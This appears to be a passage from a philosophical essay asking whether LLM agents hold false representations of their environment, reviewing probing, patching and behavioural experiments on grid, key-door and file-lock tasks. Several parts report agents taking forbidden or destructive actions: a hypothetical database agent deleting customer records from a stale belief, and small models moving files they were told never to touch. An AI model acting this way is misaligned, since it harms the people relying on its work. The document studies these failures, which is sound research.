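So far, the evidence for false content has come from what agents do. When a model's weights are open, researchers can also test premise 4 by recording the model's activations and looking for the false content there. If a false state guides an error, the agent's action should be one that would be correct if that state were true. For example, if an agent walks away from the exit of a maze, researchers should find that it represents the exit as lying in the direction it takes.

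### What a probe can and can't establish

Researchers could look for such a state by training a probe to predict the true position of the exit from a model's activations on many mazes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses the best-known use of probes, in which researchers trained a model on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Using probes, they could then read the state of the board from the model's activations with an error rate of only 1.7%. When they altered those activations, the model's predicted moves changed.

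The alterations were needed because a probe can find information that the model never uses. For example, the activations might also encode how many lines of text the maze takes up, even if no move depends on that number. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) says that probing alone gives an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) recommends intervening on the model to find out which properties it uses.

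A powerful probe may also compute an answer that the model itself never computed. If the activations only preserved the text of the maze, a large enough classifier could learn to find the shortest route from them, even if the model had never worked it out. A probe can also only distinguish the categories its trainers chose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that methods of this kind need labelled data for every concept and can't discover unlabelled ones.

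### Decoding an agent's map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether an agent's wrong moves fit its decoded state, the picture of the environment that a probe reads from the model. The agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal on square grids 7 to 15 cells wide, ranging from grids with no inner walls to full mazes. At every step the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing, and chose to go up, down, left or right. The agent could see every change and didn't need to remember anything, so any misrepresentation would be of a grid that was fully described in its context.

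Arghal and colleagues decoded a map from middle-layer activations taken at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. They trained a probe to predict, from these activations and a cell's coordinates, whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The probe's predictions for every cell formed a complete map.

The probe classified around 70% of cells correctly, but it missed many walls and often marked several neighbouring cells as the agent or the goal. Even on the largest grids, its best single guess for the position of each was less than two cells off on average. On grids 11 cells wide, a simpler, linear probe classified 39.1% of cells correctly, compared with 75.7% for the main probe.

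Arghal and colleagues then kept only the most probable cell for the agent and for the goal, calculated the best moves on the decoded map, and compared them with the agent's actual moves. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, on average across the five grid sizes. The figure was 88.4% on grids with few walls and 37.4% in full mazes. They conclude that inaccurate or fuzzy representations explain a substantial share of the failures. This result is expected if premise 4 is true, but it supports the premise only if fewer of these moves would have been optimal on the decoded map by chance.

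### How many wrong moves would fit by chance

In a constructed example, an agent is in an open room, in the same row as the goal and three cells to its left. The only optimal move is to the right, but the agent moves up. Whether that move fits the decoded map depends on where the probe places the goal.

| Decoded position of the goal | Optimal moves on the decoded map | Does "up" fit? |
|---|---|---|
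| The true cell | Right | No |
| One cell too high | Right or up | Yes |
| One cell too low | Right or down | No |
| One cell too far left or right | Right | No |

Suppose the probe's errors have nothing to do with the agent's. The probe misses the goal by one cell in a random direction, and the agent picks one of the three wrong moves at random. "Up" fits if the decoded goal is too high and "down" fits if it is too low, so the share of wrong moves that fit the map is

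(1/4 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 1/3) = 1/6.

About 17% of the errors would therefore seem to come from a false map, even though the agent had no false map at all.

The chance rate varies with the layout. In open space, two of the four moves are optimal whenever the goal is diagonal to the agent, so a move chosen without regard to the map fits half the time. In a maze without loops, only one move is optimal, so the rate is a quarter. Both reported extremes, 88.4% and 37.4%, are above these rough rates, though the 37.4% for mazes isn't far above. But the rough rates don't account for the decoded maps' resemblance to the real grids. If a decoded map had the same optimal moves as the real grid, no truly wrong move could fit it. A fairer comparison would use artificial maps that were as inaccurate as the decoded ones but had errors in random directions. Arghal and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

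They did report an inverse recovery rate, which is the share of moves suboptimal on the decoded map that were optimal on the real grid. It was 86.6% on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest. This rate helps show whether the decoded map or the real grid better explains the agent's moves, though it isn't a chance rate. Combined with the other published percentages, it implies that on the smallest grids about 13 moves in every 1,000 were optimal only on the decoded map, and about 86 only on the real grid. On the largest grids, the numbers were about 128 and 131.

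If the agent were acting on the decoded map, its moves should have fitted the map better than the real grid. On small grids, the moves fitted the real grid better, so most of the disagreement between map and grid probably comes from errors in the probe. On large grids, they fitted both equally well, which is consistent with real errors in the agent's representation but doesn't establish them. It is also less certain that the agent acts on the decoded map because the probe reads activations from before the reasoning, while the agent chooses its move afterwards, with the text of the grid still in its context. Maps decoded after the reasoning were less accurate (60%) than those decoded before it (75%).

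Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded maps did worse because choosing a single cell each for the agent and the goal discarded the model's uncertainty. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions instead, the agent's moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the real grid. However, extra candidates make it easier for any move to fit, since ten possible goals may lie in several directions. Ten random cells near the true goal would be a suitable control.

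### Replacing the activations

An intervention could show whether the agent uses the map. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of small grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and shared no optimal move. The model chose correctly on both. The researchers then replaced some of its activations on one grid with those from the other, a technique called patching, and checked whether its move changed.

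Patching a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, even at the point where the probe had decoded the map. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only at the text of the grid or at the token just before the answer. In a control that patched between grids with the same optimal move, the agent's choice stayed the same in all 144 attempts.

The success of replacing activations at all layers is weak evidence that the agent has an inner map. The later parts of the model receive information about the grid only through the activations at the grid's text, so replacing all of them is almost the same as giving the model the other grid. This would change the move of any agent that responds to the grid, with or without an inner map. Similarly, replacing the activations at every layer just before the answer is close to copying the other answer.

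Harding's test for misrepresentation also requires that correcting only the decoded position of the goal corrects the agent's move. The decoded maps meet the information criterion, but the single-layer results give no evidence that the agent uses them. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the map might be spread over many layers, in which case a narrow edit could fail even if the agent relied on the map.

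### The belief-action gap

An agent that is unsure of its position can choose badly because of that uncertainty or despite what it does know. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to measure these two kinds of error separately. The agent was again GPT-OSS-20B, on one 9-by-9 grid where it had to collect a key and open a door before it could reach the goal. The researchers used probes to estimate the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, then combined these estimates into a probability for each possible state *s*. They also fitted a model to the agent's choices to estimate *V*(*s*, *b*), how much the agent values the result of making move *b* in state *s*.

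For the move *a* that the agent actually makes, the expected regret is

Δ = E[max*ᵦ* *V*(*s*, *b*)] − E[*V*(*s*, *a*)],

where E averages over the states according to their decoded probabilities, and max*ᵦ* picks the best of the four moves. This compares the agent's move with what it could achieve if it always knew the true state. The regret splits exactly into two parts, Δ = *R* + *I*, with

*R* = max*ᵦ* E[*V*(*s*, *b*)] − E[*V*(*s*, *a*)]

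and

*I* = E[max*ᵦ* *V*(*s*, *b*)] − max*ᵦ* E[*V*(*s*, *b*)].

*R*, the belief-action gap, is how far the agent's move falls short of the best single move given its uncertainty. *I* is the value of learning the true state before choosing. In an example Okcu and colleagues constructed, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up would be worth 3.95, and choosing after learning the true state would be worth 5.34. So *R* is 1.48, *I* is 1.39, and the total regret is their sum, 2.87.

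The agent's moves fitted the decoded state better after it had reasoned. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning, while the value of knowing the true state rose from 0.214 to 0.314. However, the decoded state became less precise. On states the probes hadn't seen in training, the share of positions they identified exactly fell from 34.8% to 13.1%.

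Okcu and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning can improve the link between belief and action without sharpening the belief. But the gap can also shrink just because the probe's readings become less certain. Suppose the agent is at position A, where moving up is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0, and these values are reversed at position B. The agent moves right. If the probe is certain of A, *R* is 1. If it gives A and B equal probability, both moves have an expected value of one half and *R* is 0, even though the agent made the same bad move from the same place. To estimate how much of the fall this explains, one could make the readings from before the reasoning as uncertain as the later ones and recalculate the gap.

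The estimated values create a similar problem. Okcu and colleagues fitted them separately before and after reasoning, and the two sets of values predicted 29.2% and 45.2% of the agent's moves on held-out states. The first figure is hardly better than guessing among four possible moves. A value model that predicts the agent's choices better will also tend to assign those choices a higher value, which reduces the gap. The gap's fall from 0.467 to 0.268 is therefore uncertain evidence about how the agent makes decisions.

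### Reporting a wall and walking into it

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model questions about the grid. In three decisions where the agent moved towards a wall, the model correctly answered that this direction was blocked. In the Sokoban run described earlier, the actor reported empty floor where there was a box and then moved that way, so its move fitted its report. The three wall cases look more like failures to act on correct information, and they are evidence against explaining every wrong move as the result of misrepresentation.

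However, there are only three cases, and the model answered the questions in separate runs. It may have worked out that the way was blocked only because it was asked. If so, it lacked this information when it made the original decision, rather than ignoring it.

In a larger experiment, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points, made it choose the move it preferred at that point, and asked it six questions about the current state of the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any answer changed only 14 of those times. In 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. Most changes of move therefore didn't come from a new mistake about what the questions covered, though the agent could still have been wrong about the route further ahead.

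The agent's written reasoning had a much clearer effect on its choices. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the prompt. Adding an activation pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activations over the last stretch of reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases at best. If a false representation of the environment guides these agents, part of it may be in the reasoning they have already written.

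### Changing which answer dominates

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues had more success in changing a model's choices through its activations (*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, 2026). Their models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, answered factual questions rather than acting in an environment. The questions came with false claims, for example that the capital of France is New York. They define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in the activations in response to the input, so Paris and New York would be competing beliefs in this example.

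To measure the competition between beliefs, the researchers inserted each activation into a separate run of the same model and prompted it to describe what the activation encoded. If the description mentioned Paris, the activation counted towards Paris. A belief's dominance is the share of activations that count towards it, averaged over layers and reasoning steps.

The score here is the true answer's dominance minus the false answer's, so it is positive when the true answer dominates. For Gemma, the median score was 0.45 when the prompt contained no false answer, 0.34 when it mentioned the false answer without asserting it, and −0.35 when it asserted the false answer. The score fell to −0.40 when the prompt attributed the assertion to an encyclopedia, but only to −0.22 when it attributed the assertion to an anonymous Reddit post. The activations thus depended on the apparent quality of the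 source, as they should if the model was weighing evidence.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then strengthened the activations for the answer that the model hadn't chosen. This shifted the model towards that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer. A case counted as a shift if the relative scores of the two answers moved at all in the intended direction, even if the model's final answer stayed the same. This would happen about half the time by chance. The result still supports a causal role for these activations, whereas the single-layer patching on grids didn't.

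It is less clear that this causal role is the role of a belief. Telling Gemma to treat the user's input as authoritative lowered the score to −0.49, even though that instruction gives no evidence about the capital of France. Telling it to trust its own knowledge left the score at about zero. The measure may therefore track the answer the model is preparing to give, whether or not the model takes that answer to be true. This isn't a problem for Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who define beliefs by their role in guiding behaviour, but premise 4 requires content about how things are. A second task in which deference wouldn't matter could help to distinguish what the model takes to be true from the answer it is preparing to give.

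### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a world model can also be recovered from an agent's behaviour, without access to its activations. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each result. To recover it, they offer the agent a choice between two goals when it can pursue only one. A competent agent will choose the one it is more likely to achieve, so its first move gives information about the probabilities. A suitable series of these choices gives approximate values for them.

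Let *P* be the true probability that an action has a certain result and *P̂* the recovered estimate. Suppose that, for any goal with up to *n* successive parts, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.25 of the true value for goals with 10 parts, and within about 0.075 for goals with 100. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that optimize only for the immediate result of each action can behave perfectly without encoding these probabilities.

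The theorem makes it harder to argue that a capable agent needs no information about its environment. It proves that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. It also does little to establish misrepresentation, because the recovered model has to be approximately true. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers the agent's own, possibly mistaken, model by assuming that the agent acts almost optimally according to it. That variant could reveal false content, but it assumes that the agent has a model and largely follows it, which is what premise 4 is supposed to establish.

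The theorem also does not cover unseen changes, because it assumes that the agent can observe the full state of the environment and that the rules never change. The database agent is wrong about a state it can no longer see. An agent that uses an old numbering for weekdays has the rules wrong only because they changed after it learned them.

### Why internal findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes alone can't identify beliefs. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, a distinction they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer might accept a client's innocence while preparing the defence. An accepted claim can guide action, fit with other claims and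 appear in many settings, so a probe could find the same signs of acceptance as of belief.

According to Friedman and Duede, a belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one context to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the evidence and the stakes separately and watch what the agent does. This is difficult because someone who believes a claim without being certain of it will also check more carefully when a mistake would be serious. If the database agent rereads the configuration file only before an irreversible deletion, it may believe that the file specifies the test database and still think the check worthwhile.

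Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers need to study behaviour to understand what neural circuits do. For example, weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with electric fields, and researchers had been testing them with signals that covered the whole body. When researchers watched the fish catch prey, they found that whole-body signals mainly served communication and that prey produced much more local ones. Testing the fish with local signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that researchers would otherwise have missed. Researchers can likewise use what an agent does with a grid or a file to decide which internal states to look for and how to label them.

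Friedman and Duede go further, arguing that many of the important questions about language models can be answered without looking inside them. That seems too strong for premise 4. In the invented test with four database names, an agent that copies the last name in its context can make exactly the same errors as one that works from a stale value. Behaviour in further tasks can narrow down the explanations, but intervening on the activations could test directly whether the same state guides several different actions.

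For the database agent, an experimenter could combine the adjusted version of Harding's test with the three jobs from the previous section, changing the activations so that a probe reads "production" instead of "test" without adding anything to the context. If one state about the file guides the agent's work, this change should alter how the agent handles all three jobs and leave its unrelated work unchanged. The grid experiments fall far short of this so far, since their narrow edits to activations rarely changed even a single move. The file-lock experiment, described in the next section, also includes readouts, but it mainly serves to separate content about a file from content about the text that described it.

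## Whether the error is about the world or about the text

Suppose that a single state inside the database agent did guide it when it deleted the customer records. Premise 4 also requires that state to be false, and a sceptic can deny this without disputing any experiment. The configuration file reached the agent as a line of text in its context. That line was out of date when the clean-up script ran, but it still contained the test database's name. If the agent's state was about the line, then the state was still true.

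An earlier section covered whether the agent's state is about the file as it is now or as it was when the agent last read it. Either way, the state would be about the file, which the sceptic denies.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* gives a parallel example. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A language model that has not been retrained still answers "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict how people would complete a sentence about the capital, because most people would still write "Warsaw". The paper uses the model's training, discussed earlier, to determine which task the model is performing.

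### The fly and the pattern on the retina

Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, or content about something at a distance. A fly reflects light, the light forms a pattern on a frog's retina, and cells further along respond to the pattern. The frog's state carries information about every link in this chain. The problem is to explain why it represents something in front of the frog rather than a pattern in the frog's eye. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's human example, someone who sees a chair across the room must represent a solid object at a distance, or they wouldn't try to walk over and sit on it.

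Information alone gives the wrong answer. If a state *R* depends on a distant thing *C* only through a nearer thing *P*, then

I(*R*; *P*) ≥ I(*R*; *C*),

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. A theory on which a state represents whatever it carries most information about will therefore never prefer the fly to the retina, or the file to the text in the agent's context. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, make a related objection to recent theories that rely only on information, which they say place content at the wrong distance.

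Dretske tried to solve this problem by requiring that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing. Loewer objected that learning stops at death. He suggested that Dretske could also count the ways a creature might have learned, but wasn't sure this would work.

The database agent can learn what the file contains in many ways. It can print the file, read the script's log, hear from the colleague, or notice that the script has deleted far too many records. These texts have little in common except that they are all evidence about the file's contents. If the agent responded to all of them in the same way, including kinds of message it had never seen, it would be hard to name a kind of text that its state was about. Loewer's worry is also less serious here, because an experimenter can restart an agent from the same context, give it a new kind of message and see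 what it does.

Millikan can reply that a pattern on the retina doesn't feed a frog. But a frog can't catch food it can't see, so its past successes also depended on the light and the retinal pattern. Neander deals with this by separating means from ends. Natural selection favoured frogs that responded to patterns of light because this was a way of responding to the things that reflected the light, not the other way round.

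The same reasoning applies to an agent whose developers reward it for the final state of the databases. Training then favours responding to files by responding to tool results. On Neander's account, the agent's state is therefore about the file, though perhaps only the file as the agent found it. As before, the argument fails if the reward depends only on the transcript.

Another reason to prefer distant content, according to Shea, is that it connects what happens inside an agent with the things the agent reacts to and acts on. The line in the context helps the clean-up succeed only because it matches the file. A state only about the line would explain why the agent issued its command, but not why such commands usually work.

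### Arguments that language models represent only text

The best-known argument that language models can't connect words to the world is a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of the speakers. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never connected the word with a coconut. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that language models work in a "quoted environment", where they can process the sentence "the file names the test database" but can't get from it to the state of affairs that would make it true.

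The database agent is better placed than the octopus because it is like an octopus that can operate instruments on the island by telegraph and receive their readings. The readings still arrive as signals, but so does everything a person sees, and the same issue arises with the frog's retina.

Tool results are also better evidence than ordinary words. People often mention coconuts when there are none around, so the word is weak evidence that a coconut is present. A command that prints a file normally shows what the file contains at that moment, and would show something else if the file were different.

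*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* bases its doubts on training, arguing that a pretrained model's internal states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs as people express them in text and in ratings of the model's answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of fine-tuning. They argue that fine-tuning can give a model the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires, and that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for those relations. The two papers disagree mainly about whether human raters connect a model to the facts or only to what people think the facts are. This disagreement matters less for an agent whose reward comes from a program that inspects the databases.

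### Ruyant on language models as models of text

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant compares a language model to a city map or a scientific model, which people use to draw conclusions about something else. On his view, norms of appropriate use determine what each of these represents. A traveller who uses a map of Lisbon in Brussels is misusing it, and this doesn't make it an inaccurate map of Brussels.

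Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate text, which its makers define when they select the training data and fine-tune the model. When the model completes "Venus is a" with "planet", the output stands for an English word, not a kind of astronomical object. A conversation with a chatbot is a fiction in which the user imagines how such a conversation would go. Made-up statements aren't a defect, because the makers didn't design the model to be accurate about the world. Ruyant also considers it a misuse of the model to treat it as an agent.

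Ruyant gives three reasons for thinking that the outputs represent language. Models process tokens, which may be meaningless fragments (some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired"). Their makers train them on text, not on data about things. The makers also call them language models. The point about tokens proves little, since people use the letters in "Venus" to write about a planet even though the letters don't stand for parts of it. The name is weak evidence when the makers sell the same models as coding agents. If the makers' norms and established practice determine what a model represents, and the makers now train and sell it to change real files, those norms seem to concern files. Ruyant would say the makers are encouraging misuse, but his theory doesn't make clear when a widespread use stops being misuse.

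His point about training data is stronger, although it applies less well to an agent that developers have rewarded for results in an environment. He asks what a language model represents for the people who use it, whereas premise 4 is about what a state inside the agent represents when the agent acts. He could be right about the first question without settling the second.

### Knowledge from testimony and records

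People also depend on text for much of what they know. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that people can think about Aristotle even though their only links to him are historical writing and testimony. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* similarly argues that text about cats exists because of cats, so a model that learns from the text has a causal connection to cats. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's inputs aren't bare strings, because the words in them have a history of being used to refer to things.

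Records can mislead people just as they mislead agents. Someone who misses a train because they relied on last year's timetable was wrong about when the train would leave, even if they read the timetable correctly.

A sceptic can answer that people who read about Aristotle understand the text because they have already met other people. Stevan Harnad, who posed the original version of the grounding problem, imagined a system that knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where it would find only more symbols. The examples of Aristotle and the timetable show that text can extend a reader's contact with the world, but not that text could provide all of it.

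An agent has more than testimony about files, however, because it can open a file, change it, run a program that uses it and see the result. Its contact with a configuration file is therefore much closer than anyone's contact with Aristotle. The clinics in the EnvOS experiments are a harder case, because the agent dealt only with web pages about them. A cautious reader might say that Claude Opus 5 misrepresented the booking system's record of where each session would take place, but had no view about any building. That would still be enough for premise 4, since the record is part of the agent's environment and is different from the copy in its context.

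### What the two readings predict

If the agent's state is only about text, the simplest prediction is that it will repeat the last value it saw written. An agent with a state about the file should also be able to work out values that nobody has written down. Suppose the agent reads that a file is locked and then learns that someone has flipped the lock, without learning the result. Write *v* for the last written value (1 for locked, 0 for unlocked) and *n* for the number of flips since then. The current value is

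(*v* + *n*) mod 2,

while an agent that repeats the text will always give *v*. After an even number of flips the two answers are the same. After an odd number they are opposite, so only those cases can separate the readings.

An agent with a state about the file should also treat a log entry, a colleague's message and a printout as evidence about that same file, and it should reread the file when it has reason to think the file has changed. An agent that rereads everything before every step wouldn't meet this last prediction, because it would be following a routine.

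The evidence on whether agents reread their sources is mixed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which time passed between messages. The models often did not account for the elapsed time when deciding whether to call a tool again, and relied too much or too little on the information they already had. But Opus 5 reopened the policy record in every insurance run in EnvOS.

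A text-bound agent might do more than repeat the last value. It might predict what a check of the lock would print, which requires the same reasoning as working out whether the file is locked. An experimenter could test for this by telling the agent that the checking command is broken and always prints "unlocked". An agent with a state about the lock should expect to see "unlocked" and still leave a locked file alone. A defender of the text reading could reply that the agent leaves the file alone because it predicts what a competent person would write. On that broader reading, both accounts predict the same behaviour, so no experiment of this kind can distinguish them.

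### The file-lock experiment

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a task in which the agent has to work out values that its context doesn't state. The agent manages three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. The first message lists all the locks. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. Every message and command stays in the context, so the agent always has enough information to work out whether each file is locked. It can also use a turn to check a file's lock.

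Each flip is announced, so the experiment can show whether agents combine an old value with news about the same file, but not what they do when they have no evidence of a change.

Mouseli and Moayedi tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with and without written reasoning before each command. They measured what share of attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning, the rate was 1.4–2.3% for Qwen3-8B and 3.4–4.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, depending on how much earlier text the agent kept. Without reasoning, the rates were 22.8% and 15.2%, respectively.

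Outdated values don't explain most of these errors. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it broke the rule on log files 112 times. In 106 of these cases, the last written value was "locked" and nothing had flipped the lock since, so the text was correct and the agent moved the file anyway. On a set of saved histories, placing an accurate table of all the locks just before the command lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate only from 49% to 32%, while the model's own reasoning lowered it to 6%. Neither reading explains these failures well, because an agent that repeated the text and an agent with a true picture of the files should both have left the locked ones alone. The failures look more like cases where the agent had the correct information but didn't use it when choosing an action.

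The model's answers to questions are better evidence of outdated content. Mouseli and Moayedi asked whether a given file was currently locked and measured how strongly the model favoured "locked" over "unlocked". Their score is the probability that the model favoured "locked" more strongly for a locked file than for an unlocked one, so guessing would score 0.5. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the written value was still correct and 0.28 after an odd number of flips. A score that far below 0.5 means the model favoured the old value. Its own reasoning raised the score to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 after an odd number of flips, with or without reasoning, so its answers were close to guesses.

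Another test used pairs of histories that differed only in the first value given for one log file's lock. The lock then flipped once, so its current value was the opposite of the only one the environment had stated. The table shows how often the model moved the file. In the last row, the model received reasoning it had written for the other history in the pair.

| Reasoning before the command | Qwen3-8B, file now locked | Qwen3-8B, file now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now unlocked |
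|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 122 | 4 of 122 | 98 of 303 | 13 of 303 |
| Its own | 4 of 122 | 37 of 122 | 7 of 303 | 12 of 303 |
| From the other history | 39 of 122 | 4 of 122 | 12 of 303 | 7 of 303 |

Without reasoning, both models moved the file more often when it was locked, as an agent that repeats the text would. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B reversed this pattern, so it must have worked out values that the environment had never written. Qwen3.5-9B stopped making most of the unsafe moves but didn't make more of the correct ones, so it may just have become more cautious.

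### Reasoning as the last written text

A sceptic can accept that Qwen3-8B worked out the new value and still say that its command only followed the most recent text, which was the conclusion in its own reasoning. The swaps support this, because when Qwen3-8B received reasoning from the other history, it acted on that reasoning and against the evidence in its context. In all but at most two pairs, changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed did not alter whether the model moved the file.

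However, the command didn't follow the lock value last written in the reasoning. On histories without a flip, Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about the lock in the model's finished reasoning, for instance from "locked" to "unlocked". Only one pair showed a change in whether the model moved the file. In one case the edited reasoning listed a file as unlocked but still included the words "don't touch", and the agent left it alone. The command seems to follow the plan in the reasoning. If anything in these agents represents the lock, it probably has its effect earlier, while the model is writing the plan.

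Mouseli and Moayedi also chose histories in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then announced a flip that locked it. Even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, the same lock had also flipped earlier, and in its reasoning the model often described the new flip as happening "again" but still concluded that the file was unlocked. When the researchers labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 in a fresh set of runs. The labels contained no lock values, so they should help an agent that loses count while trying to track what has happened to the file, but not one that only repeats its old note.

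Qwen3.5-9B's behavior was closer to rereading for a reason. In the same histories, it checked the file in 7 of 75 cases without the announcement and in 36 with it, and the number of times it moved the file fell from 40 to 1. An announcement about a different file would be a useful control, since an agent might check whatever a message mentions.

### One picture of the file or several lookups

If one state about the lock guided everything the agent did, both its answers and its commands should depend on that state. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this with the model's reasoning turned off, using two histories that differed in one lock value. They patched activations from one history into the other at chosen places in the text and measured how much of the difference in output this reproduced. In Qwen3-8B, patching the later parts of the history reproduced up to 57% of the difference in the command,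 but at most 19% of the difference in the answer to the question about the lock. Patching the words of the question reproduced up to 72% of the difference in the answer. This split also appeared in flipped pairs where both the answer and the command followed the old value.

This is evidence against a single stored picture of the file, at least when these models don't reason. They seem to process the history separately for each purpose. But this is weaker evidence against world-directed content than it may appear. A model can't start on a question before reading it, so we should expect the question's words to affect the answer. Going back to the history for each question is also compatible with using it to get information about the world, just as a traveller who checks the timetable before each journey still uses it to find out about trains. The finding does make it harder to claim that one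 false state explains several errors, and the earlier test with the clean-up script, the load test and the setup instructions depended on that kind of explanation.

### From two small models to the strongest agents

Both models come from one developer and have only about 8 or 9 billion parameters. Only Qwen3-8B clearly favoured outdated values in its answers, so this preference isn't general to language models. Mouseli and Moayedi also ran versions of Qwen3 with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Reasoning reduced violations at every size, by 20.5 percentage points in the 8-billion version but only 11.5 in the largest. Agents without reasoning gradually improved as the models grew. The failures without reasoning may therefore be much rarer in the strongest agents, which also usually reason before they act.

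The finding that commands depend on written reasoning may carry over better, since it appeared in both models on histories without a flip, and Okcu and colleagues found something similar in a larger model on a grid. But a much larger model may be able to work out a lock's value without writing anything down, and would then have less need to follow its written reasoning when the history contradicts it.

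For the strongest agents, the best evidence so far is from EnvOS. Claude Sonnet 5 calculated payments that appeared nowhere in its context, and Opus 5 reread a record that might have changed, although it relied on outdated records in the clinic task. A cleaner test would be to tell an agent that a file's lock has been flipped without giving the resulting state, which requires no access to the model's weights. An experimenter could run this test on either model and vary the source, reporting one flip in a system message, another through a colleague and a third in a log. An agent that repeats text would do no better than the small models did without reasoning. If the agent gets the lock right whatever the mix of sources, it would be hard to describe what it is doing without mentioning the file.

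## Whether a correctable false state is a belief

Suppose a thermostat's sensor sticks at 15 degrees while the room warms to 22, so the heating stays on. If a thermostat represents anything, this one misrepresents the temperature, and it does what would be right in a colder room. If it also had two working sensors and a rule to discard any reading the other two contradict, it would drop the false reading and turn the heating off. The error would be systematic and correctable, yet few people would say that the thermostat had a false belief. Premise 5, that a state with this role is a belief or close to one, therefore needs more support than the errors and corrections provide.

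The thermostat's main limitation is that it can use its reading in only one way and can't combine it with anything else. Someone who believes that a room is cold might put on a jumper, close a window or warn a guest, or do nothing because the room is for storing wine. What they do also depends on their goals and other beliefs.

The bent-stick illusion falls short of belief for a different reason. The visual state has detailed content that could guide many actions, but someone who knows the stick is straight doesn't rely on that state when deciding whether the stick would make a good tent pole. Evidence that the stick is straight changes their plans, but the stick still looks bent.

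Some agents clearly do more than a thermostat does. Claude Sonnet 5 combined an outdated policy limit with the amount claimed and the deductible, and agents in *Experience Rot* applied an old numbering of weekdays to a new day. There is much less evidence that one false state serves many goals, because agents in these experiments usually had only one task that depended on the false value.

We also expect beliefs to last, and to show in both speech and action, but neither expectation is strict. A person can believe something for a minute and then forget it. A man who moved his kitchen bin last week may say correctly that it is by the door, then drop a teabag where it used to stand. One slip doesn't show that he lacks the belief, but if he did this every day, it would be unclear what he believed. It is similarly unclear what the small models in the file-lock experiment believed, because they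 seemed to process the history separately for answers and commands.

### Acting as if nothing had changed

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a broad pattern of actual and potential behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which someone who believes *P* tends to do what would fulfil their desires, "whatever they are", if *P* and their other beliefs were true. This is close to premise 2, since an agent that acts on a stale value does what would have been right if the value had not changed.

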